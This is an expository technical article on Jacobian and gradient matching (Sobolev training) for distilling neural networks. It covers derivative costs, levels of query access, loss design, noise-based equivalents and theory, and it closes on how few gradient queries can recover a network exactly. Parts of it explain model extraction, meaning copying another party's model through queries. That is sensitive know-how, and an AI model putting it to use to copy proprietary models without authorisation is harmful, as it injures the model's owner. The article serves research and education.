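# Jacobian and gradient matching as a signal for copying a neural network

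## What is a network's Jacobian, and what can a copy learn from it?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, passes them through a series of layers, and returns another list of numbers. The weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, determine which function it is, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. An image classifier with ten classes returns ten scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. A language model ends the same way, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

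Someone who can run a network can copy it without seeing its weights. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and train a second network to produce the same outputs. This procedure is called distillation, and the first network is the teacher and the second is the student. Engineers often distil their own models, usually to get a smaller one. Security researchers call it model extraction when an outsider copies somebody else's model using only queries.

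Ordinary distillation uses only the values of the teacher's outputs. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) pointed out that when the function to be learned is itself a neural network, anyone who has that network can also compute its derivatives, though people generally don't. Training on derivatives as well as values is called Sobolev training. In distillation, where the derivatives come from a teacher, it is also called Jacobian matching. Its usefulness for copying a network depends first on what the derivatives contain and how hard they are to obtain.

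### Values and slopes

A network that takes $D$ numbers as input and returns $k$ numbers has an input gradient for each output. This gradient is the list of $D$ derivatives that give the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. The Jacobian is a table with $k$ rows and $D$ columns, where each row is the input gradient of one output. Multiplying the Jacobian by a direction in input space gives the directional derivative, the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves in that direction.

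For a small step $\Delta x$, values and slopes combine into a forecast of the output nearby:

$$f(x+\Delta x) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\Delta x$$

Many networks use the ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. The Jacobian's forecast is exact as long as the step stays on the same piece, as *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) notes, but the Jacobian does not show where that piece ends.

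A small example shows what the slopes add. Let the teacher be $T(x_1,x_2) = (x_1^2,\ x_1x_2)$ and the student $S(x_1,x_2) = (x_1,\ 2x_1)$. At the point (1, 2) both return (1, 2), and a person who compared them only there would call the copy perfect. Their Jacobians at that point are

$$J_T = \begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{bmatrix} \qquad J_S = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

At (1.1, 2.1), the teacher returns (1.21, 2.31) and the student returns (1.1, 2.2), which is 0.11 too low on both outputs. Multiplying the teacher's Jacobian at (1, 2) by the step (0.1, 0.1) gives a change of (0.2, 0.3). This predicts a teacher output of (1.2, 2.3), which is only 0.01 too low on each output.

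The rows also show where the student is wrong. Its first output rises half as fast as it should with $x_1$, and its second output does not depend on $x_2$. Value queries, which return only the output at a point, can miss the second fault for a long time. On the line $x_2 = 2$, the teacher's second output equals $2x_1$, which is the student's formula, so value queries there would never reveal a difference in that output. One gradient query, which returns an input gradient along with the value, reveals the fault at any point on that line.

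Well-chosen value queries can provide the same information. The teacher's output is (1.21, 2.2) at (1.1, 2) and (1, 2.1) at (1, 2.1). Subtracting the output at (1, 2) from each and dividing by 0.1 gives (2.1, 2) and (0, 1) as the columns of the Jacobian, with only the 2.1 slightly wrong. This finite-difference method needs one extra query per input number, and its accuracy depends on the step size. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large step gives a poor approximation, while a very small one leaves a difference so tiny that rounding errors swamp it.

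Estimating the Jacobian of a real image classifier by finite differences takes far more than two extra queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) worked with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 input numbers. Finite differences would take 150,529 value queries at a single image. If each gradient query returned one row of the Jacobian, 1,000 queries would be enough. Each would return 150,528 numbers, while a value query returns at most 1,000.

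This is the main reason to expect that gradients save queries, but the saving is smaller than the count of numbers suggests. Natural images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel settings, and a student that needs to work on natural images may have little use for the teacher's slopes in directions that lead out of that slice.

The Jacobian also suits copying because its size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, this means one can compare the Jacobians of two networks with entirely different architectures. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the Jacobian. Matching it therefore constrains the function a student computes, but not how the student computes it.

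### What derivatives cost to compute

A forward pass is one run of the network from inputs to outputs. To get derivatives, software runs the forward pass, keeps the intermediate results, and then works backward from one chosen output. It multiplies by the derivative of each operation and adds up the contributions where paths join. The teacher's second output above has only one operation, the product $x_1x_2$. Its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_2$ and $x_1$, so the backward pass at (1, 2) yields the row (2, 1). This technique is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, is a special case of it.

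One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, however many inputs there are. Baydin and colleagues report that this takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the figure at about four to five times. In Baydin and colleagues' timing test on a function of 50 variables from physical chemistry, computing the gradient by reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function, while finite differences took 28.63 times as long.

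Large networks spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplications, so we can estimate the arithmetic in a gradient query by counting matrix products. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, does this for a single layer. The backward pass contains two matrix products, each taking as much arithmetic as the one in the forward pass. One produces the derivatives for the layer's weights, and the other carries the derivatives back to the previous layer. Training needs both, which is why Epoch AI, a research group, finds that a backward pass in training usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An input gradient doesn't require the weight derivatives, so a gradient query needs only the forward product and one backward product per layer, or about as much arithmetic as two value queries.

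Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to one output and needs its own backward pass, so the full matrix for a 1,000-class model takes 1,000 passes. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Forward mode instead carries derivatives along during the forward pass and gives the derivative of all the outputs in one chosen input direction. According to the documentation of JAX, a widely used numerical library, computing the function's value together with either one row or one directional derivative takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the function. The whole matrix therefore takes far more computation than a single row or direction when there are many inputs and many outputs.

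The backward pass also takes memory because it needs the intermediate results from the forward pass, so storage grows with the depth of the network. Figures in *How To Scale Your Model* imply that a language model with 64 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each layer needs roughly 21 megabytes for every input token if the software stores all of these results. Recomputing some of them during the backward pass reduces the memory needed but requires more arithmetic.

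### Two other things with similar names

In machine learning, "gradient" usually means the derivatives of the loss, a single number that measures a network's error, with respect to the weights. Training uses these to decide how to change each weight. The same backward pass can also produce derivatives with respect to the input, but they carry different information. Consider a network with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, where $w = 3$ and the input is $x = 2$. Here the derivative of the output with respect to the input is 3, which reveals the model's weight, while the derivative with respect to the weight is 2, which reveals the input data.

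*Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses "gradient matching" in a different sense, for a method of shrinking a training set. The method starts with a randomly initialised network and computes the gradient of its loss with respect to its weights twice, once on real images and once on a handful of synthetic ones. It then alters the synthetic images' pixels until the two gradients match, trains the network briefly on those images, and repeats this over many steps and many random initialisations. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks trained on ten synthetic images per class reached 97.4% accuracy, against 99.6% with the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, 50 synthetic images per class gave 53.9%, against 84.8% with the whole dataset.

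Gradient matching for compressing datasets involves no teacher, and it changes the data to make the gradients match. Zhao and colleagues draw this contrast with distillation. The term is still used this way. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) lists gradient matching among the methods for compressing datasets, and reports that a related approach, which matches whole stretches of training, now gets better results. In the copying of networks, gradient matching changes the student's weights so that its input gradients match the teacher's.

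### Levels of access

What a copier can train on depends on what the teacher's owner lets a query return. From least to most revealing, the levels are roughly these:

1. Text or labels. The query returns the generated text, or the name of the winning class.
2. Probabilities. The query also returns the model's scores for some or all of the possible outputs. Jagielski and colleagues split this level further, from the score of the top class alone up to the raw logits of every class.
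3. Input gradients. The query also returns how an output would respond to small changes in the input.
4. Hidden states. The query returns the numbers that pass between the layers.
5. Weights. Whoever has these, and the architecture they belong to, can compute all the rest.

The levels are ordered by how much of the network's internal workings each one exposes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their internals differ, whereas hidden states and weights are specific to one implementation. Access to hidden states doesn't automatically include gradients, though, and other orders are possible. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that outside safety testers might get. It puts logits and a view of the model's internal activations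 under "grey-box" access, and gradients one step higher, under "white-box".

Papers define these colour terms differently, so it is safer to state what the query returns. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls access grey once the model returns its answer with a probability. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals.

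A developer can also give gradient access without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that would let testers use some white-box tools while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations today use black-box access, meaning evaluators can only send queries and see outputs.

### What counts as a good copy

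A student can be scored on task accuracy or on fidelity. Task accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If a teacher labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a student that reproduces all of its labels has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a student that labels every image correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues, who drew this distinction for model extraction, treat functional equivalence as the extreme case of fidelity, in which the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. Derivatives are supposed to improve data efficiency, which is how few training inputs or queries a student needs to reach a given accuracy or fidelity.

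Fidelity depends on what one compares, such as labels or output values, and on which inputs one tests. Suppose the two functions from the earlier example are classifiers that pick the class with the larger output, and both inputs are positive. The student $S$ always picks the second class, while the teacher $T$ picks the second class when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ and the first when it is smaller. If $x_2$ is larger at every test point, the two agree on every label, although their output values differ almost everywhere. At (2, 1), the teacher returns (4, 2) and picks the first class, while the student returns (2, 4) and picks the second.

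A different student does better than $S$. It is the affine function $(2x_1 - 1,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, which matches the teacher's value and Jacobian at (1, 2). Its predicted class changes at $x_2 = 1$, whereas $S$ predicts the same class everywhere. At (2, 0.5), this student and the teacher both predict the first class. At (3, 2), which is further from (1, 2), the student predicts the second class and the teacher predicts the first.

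## How is a student trained to match a teacher's derivatives?

A little algebra is enough to find the affine student above, which matches the toy teacher's value and Jacobian at (1, 2). A neural network student has to approach such a match gradually, through small weight changes that reduce a loss.

### The Sobolev loss

The data for ordinary distillation are inputs $x_i$ paired with the teacher's outputs $T(x_i)$. Czarnecki and colleagues extend each pair with the teacher's derivatives at $x_i$, up to some order $K$, and train the student $S$ to minimise

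$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(S(x_i),T(x_i)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j\big(D^jS(x_i),\,D^jT(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term, $\ell$, is the usual distillation loss. $D^j$ stands for the $j$-th derivatives with respect to the input, and $\ell_j$ measures how far the student's derivatives are from the teacher's. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

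Their experiments use $K = 1$. A ReLU network with a linear output layer has second derivatives of zero wherever they exist, so there is nothing further to match. With squared errors, the loss at one input is

$$\|T(x)-S(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|J_T(x)-J_S(x)\|_F^2$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. For the toy teacher and the original student $S$ at (1, 2), the value term is zero. The Jacobians differ by 1 in the top left entry and 1 in the bottom right, so the second term is $2\lambda$, and training has something to correct.

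The weight $\lambda$ has no natural default, because the right value depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 divides every derivative by 255 and the squared Jacobian error by 65,025, even though the networks' outputs stay the same.

Related methods penalise the size of a network's own Jacobian, usually to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. This pushes all slopes towards zero, whereas the Sobolev loss pushes the student's slopes towards the teacher's, which may be steep. Any method for estimating the size of one network's Jacobian also works for the mismatch between two, because the difference $T-S$ is itself a function with Jacobian $J_T-J_S$.

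### Matching random projections

Matching the full Jacobian of a 1,000-class model would take 1,000 backward passes through the student at every training step. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this with a stochastic version of the loss. At each step, they draw a new random unit vector $v$, with one entry per output, and use it to combine the outputs into a single number, $v\cdot f(x)$. One backward pass gives the input gradient of that number, $v^\top J$, which is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. The loss compares the teacher's gradient with the student's.

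On average this loses nothing. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use the identity

$$\|J\|_F^2 = k\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^\top J\|^2\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over random $v$. Suppose a student with two outputs has a single wrong entry in its Jacobian, in the first row, and is off there by 1. The projected error is $v_1^2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 but averages one half. Multiplying by $k=2$ gives 1, the correct total. A single draw may miss the fault almost entirely, but a long run of draws will not.

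The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of projections in a batch. On MNIST, with batches of 100 images, Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian size as the exact calculation. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also reports no loss of accuracy from random projection, in a test with 2,000 MNIST training images. Both results come from small classifiers and penalties that don't involve a teacher, so they are stronger evidence for the estimator than for its use in distillation.

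The teacher and the student have to use the same $v$, so an outsider who copies a model this way needs an interface that returns the gradient of a chosen mixture of outputs. If the interface returns only the gradient for one named class, picking the class at random also gives the right average, but the estimates vary more when a few classes account for most of the error.

You can also project on the input side, by choosing a random input direction $u$ and matching the directional derivatives $Ju$. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses output-side vectors to estimate Jacobian norms because PyTorch's input-side routine runs an additional forward pass.

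### One training step

With a single projection, a training step on one input goes as follows:

1. Run the teacher forward to get $T(x)$ and backward to get $v^\top J_T$. These are fixed targets, so a copier can store them and reuse them.
2. Run the student forward to get $S(x)$.
3. Run the student backward, from $v\cdot S(x)$ to the input, to get $v^\top J_S$.
4. Add the value error and the weighted slope error.
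5. Differentiate this total with respect to the student's weights, and adjust the weights.

Step 5 is unusual because the software has to differentiate through the backward pass of step 3 as well as the forward pass of step 2, as the student's input gradient depends on the weights. Drucker and Le Cun described this method, called double backpropagation, in 1992. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the forward and backward passes together as one network of twice the depth, to which ordinary backpropagation applies.

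Gradient descent can adjust a one-neuron student's weights to bring its slope closer to the teacher's. Let the student be $S(x)=a\max(0,\,wx+b)$, with $a=1$, $w=2$ and $b=-1$, and let the teacher's slope be 3 everywhere. At $x=1$ the neuron is active because $wx+b=1$ is positive, so the student's slope is $aw=2$. The squared slope error is $(aw-3)^2=1$. Its derivatives are $2(aw-3)w=-4$ with respect to $a$ and $2(aw-3)a=-2$ with respect to $w$. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 changes $a$ to 1.4 and $w$ to 2.2, which raises the student's slope to 3.08.

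The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero because $b$ does not appear in $aw$. Yet $b$ helps set where the neuron switches on. At $x=0.4$ the original neuron is inactive, so the slope is 0 and the squared error is 9. Raising $b$ just past −0.8 would activate the neuron and cut the error to 1, but the error is constant on each side of that jump, so its derivative does not reflect the improvement. In this student, only value errors at inputs where the neuron is active can change $b$.

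Etmann proves in general that, in a ReLU network with linear outputs, a loss on input gradients has zero derivative with respect to every bias and jumps whenever a weight change switches a neuron on or off for some input. Averaging over a batch of inputs smooths these jumps, as Etmann shows on a small network fitted to a sine curve. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) replaces the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose slope changes gradually, for a loss that contains second derivatives.

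Etmann also counts how many times training multiplies by a layer's weights during forward and backward passes, leaving out the products that form the weight derivatives. Ordinary training of a network with $L$ layers takes $2L-1$ of these multiplications. Adding a loss on one input gradient raises the count to $5L-2$ in general, or $4L-1$ for a ReLU network with linear outputs. For ten layers, the count rises from 19 to 48, or to 39 in the ReLU case. A loss on the full Jacobian of a ten-layer network with 1,000 outputs would take about 29,000 multiplications, or about 20,000 with a shortcut that Etmann found for ReLU networks.

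Measured training times are a little better than the counts. Training with one random projection took Hoffman and colleagues about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network, and about twice as long for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Distillation adds the time for the teacher's passes. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Srinivas and Fleuret cut the batch size to 8 for photographs of indoor scenes because the Jacobian calculation used so much memory, whereas they used 128 for the much smaller CIFAR-100 images.

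### What the theory guarantees

A loss is only useful if some student can bring it close to zero. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that networks with smooth activation functions can approximate both a function and its derivatives arbitrarily closely. Czarnecki and colleagues extended this to ReLU networks and first derivatives. They showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can match, to within any tolerance, the values and first derivatives of any function whose first derivatives are continuous on a closed and bounded region.

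The proof starts from Hornik's network of smooth S-shaped units and replaces each unit's curve with a chain of short straight segments. Each segment joins two nearby points on the curve, so its slope equals the curve's slope somewhere between them. If the curve's slope changes little between those points, the segment's slope is close to it throughout. A sum of ReLU units can produce any such chain.

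Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that if a student's values approach the teacher's everywhere, its slopes cannot approach any continuous function other than the teacher's slopes. But at a finite set of training points, a ReLU network can fit any values together with any gradients, including false ones. In one dimension, such a network can be built by placing a short straight segment with the required height and slope at each training point and bringing the function back to zero before the next point. A training loss of zero therefore doesn't show that the target gradients were the teacher's, or that the student resembles the teacher anywhere between the training points.

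These results also leave the student's size open. In practice, people fix the student's architecture before training and often make it smaller than the teacher's. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020) studied fixed architectures in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*. Networks with a fixed architecture can match some functions arbitrarily closely in values and slopes but never exactly. Getting ever closer to such a function forces at least some weights to grow without bound. In their experiments with Sobolev training, the weights grew slowly while the error fell fast, but they warn that other targets might need much faster growth.

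The classical guarantee is enough for functions with finitely many inputs and outputs, which include every image classifier. It breaks down for operators, which take whole functions as inputs. In *Universal Approximation of Nonlinear Operators and Their Derivatives*, de Feo (2026) shows that approximation can fail even for linear operators if the error in the derivative is measured in the worst of infinitely many directions. The guarantee holds if the error is averaged over directions, or measured in the worst case over a more limited set of them.

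Training may fail to find a good student even when one exists, but Cocola and Hand (2020) proved in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that it succeeds in one setting. Their student has a single hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons and one output. Each of the $n$ training inputs has a target value and $k$ directional derivatives. Training adjusts only the hidden layer's weights, which start out random, and follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs all have length one, and no two may be identical or exact opposites. If the neurons have no bias, the derivatives' directions must also be nearly perpendicular to the input.

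If the network is wide enough, the combined squared error in values and slopes shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_* t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda_*$ measures how independently the network can adjust its values and slopes. In a very wide network, each neuron has to move only slightly to fit the data, so few neurons switch on or off, and the equations governing the errors stay close to their initial form.

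Cocola and Hand's proof requires a width proportional to $n^6k^4/\lambda_*^4$, among other factors, and their lower bound on $\lambda_*$ falls as $1/n^2$. In the worst case, the width therefore grows at least as fast as $n^{14}$, which is $10^{28}$ for 100 training inputs. They expect that a finer analysis would lower the exponent. The theorem covers only the fit to the training points and doesn't establish how many points a student needs to match the teacher on other inputs.

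### Matching slopes by adding noise

A student can also learn about the teacher's derivatives without querying its gradients. Both networks receive the same training input with a little random noise added, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) argue that this is equivalent to Jacobian matching.

To see how far that holds, take one output and write $g=T-S$ for the gap between the networks. Let the noise $\xi$ be Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each input number. For small noise,

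$$g(x+\xi)\approx g+\xi\cdot\nabla g+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\xi$$

where $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the gap at $x$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Squaring and averaging over the noise removes the terms with an odd number of factors of $\xi$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\xi)^2\big]=g^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2+\sigma^2\,g\,\Delta g+\text{higher orders}$$

where $\Delta g$, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of $g$ along each input axis. The first term is ordinary distillation and the second is Jacobian matching.

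Srinivas and Fleuret omit the third term because they expand $g$ only to first order before squaring. They give the remainder as order $\sigma^4$, but the missing term is of order $\sigma^2$, the same as the Jacobian term. For $g(x)=x^2$, the exact average at $x=1$ is $1+6\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$. Their formula gives $1+4\sigma^2$, and the missing term is the other $2\sigma^2$.

The extra term can also be negative. If the gap between student and teacher is $g(x)=1-x^2$, their slopes match at $x=0$ but their values differ by 1. The average squared error under noise is $1-2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$, which is less than the error of 1 without noise when $\sigma$ is small. Training with noise can therefore favour a student whose gap closes quickly on either side of the training point, which is unrelated to matching slopes there.

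The term $g\,\Delta g$ vanishes in two cases. When the student already matches the teacher's value, $g$ is zero, so the equivalence becomes more accurate late in training. When both are ReLU networks and the noise stays within one linear piece of each, $\Delta g$ is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret's claim that the remainder is exactly zero for piecewise-linear networks holds only when the noise doesn't cross into another piece.

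Noise that crosses a boundary provides information that the Jacobian lacks. Suppose the two networks agree at $x$ and everywhere else up to a boundary on one side of it, beyond which their difference grows with a slope of 1. The average squared error under noise is $0.5\sigma^2$ if the boundary is right next to $x$, about $0.075\sigma^2$ if it is $\sigma$ away, and about $0.0002\sigma^2$ if it is $3\sigma$ away. The Jacobian loss at $x$ is zero in every case, so noise can have an advantage for copying.

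Subtracting $g(x)$ before squaring isolates the slopes. The average of $(g(x+\xi)-g(x))^2$ is $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2$ plus higher-order terms, with no $g\,\Delta g$ term. For $g(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, the average is $4\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$, and its leading term equals $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2$. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses this kind of difference to estimate the size of a single network's Jacobian from outputs alone.

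The teacher must be given the same noisy input as the student. If the student is given the noisy input but its target is the teacher's output at the clean one, the loss gains a term $\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2$, which shrinks the student's derivatives. Srinivas and Fleuret derive this as a way to make networks robust to noise, but it is the wrong loss for copying a teacher.

The equivalence also holds only on average over the noise. Each noisy value query tests a single random direction, so replacing one gradient query takes many value queries.

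Choosing the directions well reduces that number. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) note that most random directions lead away from anything resembling real data, and they use the teacher's gradient to pick better ones. They take a randomly weighted sum of the teacher's output probabilities, compute its gradient with respect to the input image, and shift the image a short distance along that gradient. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs at the shifted image.

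Geometry suggests why this should help. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, but the gradients of ten probabilities that sum to 1 span at most nine dimensions. A random direction has on average only 0.3% of its squared length in that subspace, and the rest has no first-order effect on the teacher's output. On CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues found that students trained this way had Jacobians noticeably closer to the teacher's, while Gaussian noise barely improved on plain distillation. Gradients from a separate network trained like the teachers also worked. However, the method rarely tests directions in which the teacher's output is flat but the student's is not.

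### Which output to differentiate

A student can be trained to match the derivatives of a classifier's logits, probabilities, or log-probabilities. The gradients of the logits are partly arbitrary, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 2020 paper by Srinivas and Fleuret shows that adding any function $q(x)$ of the input to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions and loss unchanged, but changes each logit's input gradient by $\nabla q$.

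*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. The altered network adds the same multiple of the activations at one corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. This leaves its probabilities unchanged but badly distorts logit-based maps of which parts of an image matter. A student trained to match this network's logit gradients would be learning to copy a pattern that has no effect on any prediction.

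Log-probabilities do not have this problem. For class $i$ with logit $f_i$ and probability $p_i$,

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j$$

Adding the same function $q$ to every logit does not change the gradients of the log-probabilities. In $\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, it adds $\nabla q$ to the first term and subtracts it once in the sum, because the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if one network has logits $(x, 0)$ and another has $(6x, 5x)$, their logit gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(6, 5)$, but the gradient of $\log p_1$ is $1-p_1$ in both. Random projections of the logits, $v\cdot f$, are also unaffected by the shift if the entries of $v$ sum to zero, because the shift then cancels.

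Czarnecki and colleagues used log-probabilities when they distilled agents that play Atari games. Their loss adds the mismatch in projected log-probability gradients to the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it brought the students closer to their teachers. In 2018, Srinivas and Fleuret matched logits and their gradients instead. These two targets are consistent, since a student that reproduces the logits should also reproduce their gradients, but they constrain the student more than is needed to match the teacher's predictions.

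Gradients of the probabilities are also well defined, but they become small when the teacher is confident. The gradient of $p_i$ is $p_i$ times the gradient of $\log p_i$. When one class has nearly all the probability, no class has large values for both factors, so there is little left to match. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found that penalising the logit Jacobian worked somewhat better than penalising the probability Jacobian. That method has no teacher and only makes derivatives smaller, so the finding doesn't show which Jacobian a student should match.

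### Which errors to count

The loss on the values also suggests a loss on the slopes. When Srinivas and Fleuret apply their noise argument to cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, the slope term becomes

$$-\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\nabla T_i\cdot\nabla S_i}{S_i}$$

where $T_i$ and $S_i$ are now probabilities. This term grows very large when the student gives a class a tiny probability. It also keeps falling as the student's slope grows along the teacher's, even after the two are equal. The expansion has again dropped terms of order $\sigma^2$, and here they remain even if the logits are linear, because the softmax itself curves. Srinivas and Fleuret found squared error much better in practice and easier to tune.

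The noise argument is a weaker guide to how much to weight the slope term. Srinivas and Fleuret gave the value and slope losses equal weight in their CIFAR-100 distillation, which corresponds to noise with $\sigma=1$ in their formula. In the same paper, noise of 0.4 cut an ordinary network's accuracy on these images from 64.78% to 17.69%, so $\sigma=1$ is far outside the range where a small-noise expansion is reliable.

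To save computation, they matched only the Jacobian row for the correct class, and suggested using the row for the teacher's largest output when labels are not available. This takes one backward pass, like a random projection, but it leaves the other rows unmatched. In the toy example at (1, 2), the teacher's second output is larger. Matching only the second row would reveal that the student does not use $x_2$, but not that its first output rises at half the correct rate.

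For transfer between very different networks, they normalised the gradients first:

$$\left\|\frac{\nabla T}{\|\nabla T\|}-\frac{\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|}\right\|^2$$

The squared distance between the student's and teacher's gradients, after each is scaled to unit length, equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is zero whenever the gradients point the same way, even if one is a hundred times longer. This helps when the two networks' outputs are on different scales, but matching only directions doesn't train the student to reproduce how much the teacher's output changes when the input changes.

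### Why the slope loss can stall in deep networks

Srinivas and Fleuret also tried Jacobian matching in a harder setting. The teacher was a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The student was a nine-layer network of a different design, learning to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. When they matched Jacobians at the output, the optimiser could not reduce the Jacobian loss at all.

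They then moved the match to earlier layers. At a chosen depth, they summed the squared activations over all channels to get an attention map, a coarse picture of where the network responds most. They took the input gradient of the map's strongest point in the teacher and matched it to the gradient at the same point in the student. With ten training images per class, and averaged over two runs, the Jacobian loss fell by these amounts during training:

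| Teacher layer | Student layer | Reduction in Jacobian loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 25.88% |
| 15 | 4 | 15.59% |
| 27 | 6 | 11.55% |
| 33 | 8 | 1.25% |

Srinivas and Fleuret attribute the pattern to a "second-order" vanishing gradient. In an ordinary vanishing gradient, the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers, so little reaches the early ones. Double backpropagation sends the signal through the layers more than once, so it can shrink further.

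This is a conjecture, and depth alone may not explain the stall. In a chain of purely linear layers, the slope loss and the value loss give the weights equally weak training signals, yet value matching worked in these experiments. Another possible cause is the zero bias derivatives and sudden jumps that Etmann describes, since a deeper ReLU network has more neurons that can switch. The comparison also changes two things at once, because greater depth gives the student more layers to train through and probably makes the teacher's gradient a more complicated target.

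Matching at an early layer is a workaround that requires access to the teacher's hidden layers and to gradients taken from them. The teacher's owner has this access, but an outsider with gradient queries gets only the derivatives of the final outputs.

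## How few gradient queries are needed to recover a network exactly?

An outsider who gets only the derivatives of the final outputs can recover some networks exactly by solving equations instead of training a student. Each query supplies some equations, and there must be at least as many equations as unknown weights, which gives a first estimate of how many queries are needed.

### Counting equations

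A linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ has $d$ weights, and $d$ value queries are enough to find them if the inputs are linearly independent. Fewer are never enough, because some direction is then perpendicular to every queried input, and changing $w$ along that direction changes none of the answers. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) uses the linear case to show that the number of queries needed to learn a ReLU neuron also grows at least in proportion to $d$.

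One gradient query recovers the linear model, because its gradient is $w$ at every input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to a classifier that outputs the probability $f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Its gradient is $f(1-f)\,w$, so dividing by $f(1-f)$ gives the weights. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, one query that returns both the gradient and the value replaces 784 queries that return only the value.

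A polynomial of degree $n$ in one variable has $n+1$ coefficients, so its values at $n+1$ points determine it. If the slope at each point is also known, each point gives two equations, and $\lceil (n+1)/2\rceil$ points are enough (the brackets mean rounding up). Czarnecki and colleagues give $\lceil n/2\rceil$, which is right for odd $n$ but one too few for even $n$. For $n=2$ their formula gives one point, but $x^2$ and the constant 0 have the same value and slope at $x=0$.

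For any family of functions, let $K$ be the smallest number such that two members that agree at any $K$ distinct points must be identical. Czarnecki and colleagues also claim that comparing slopes as well as values never raises $K$, since it only rules out more candidates. This claim is of little use for ReLU networks, because two of them can be identical except in a region where one particular neuron is active. Any number of points can miss that region, so $K$ is infinite with or without slopes. To recover a ReLU network, one has to choose each query based on earlier answers.

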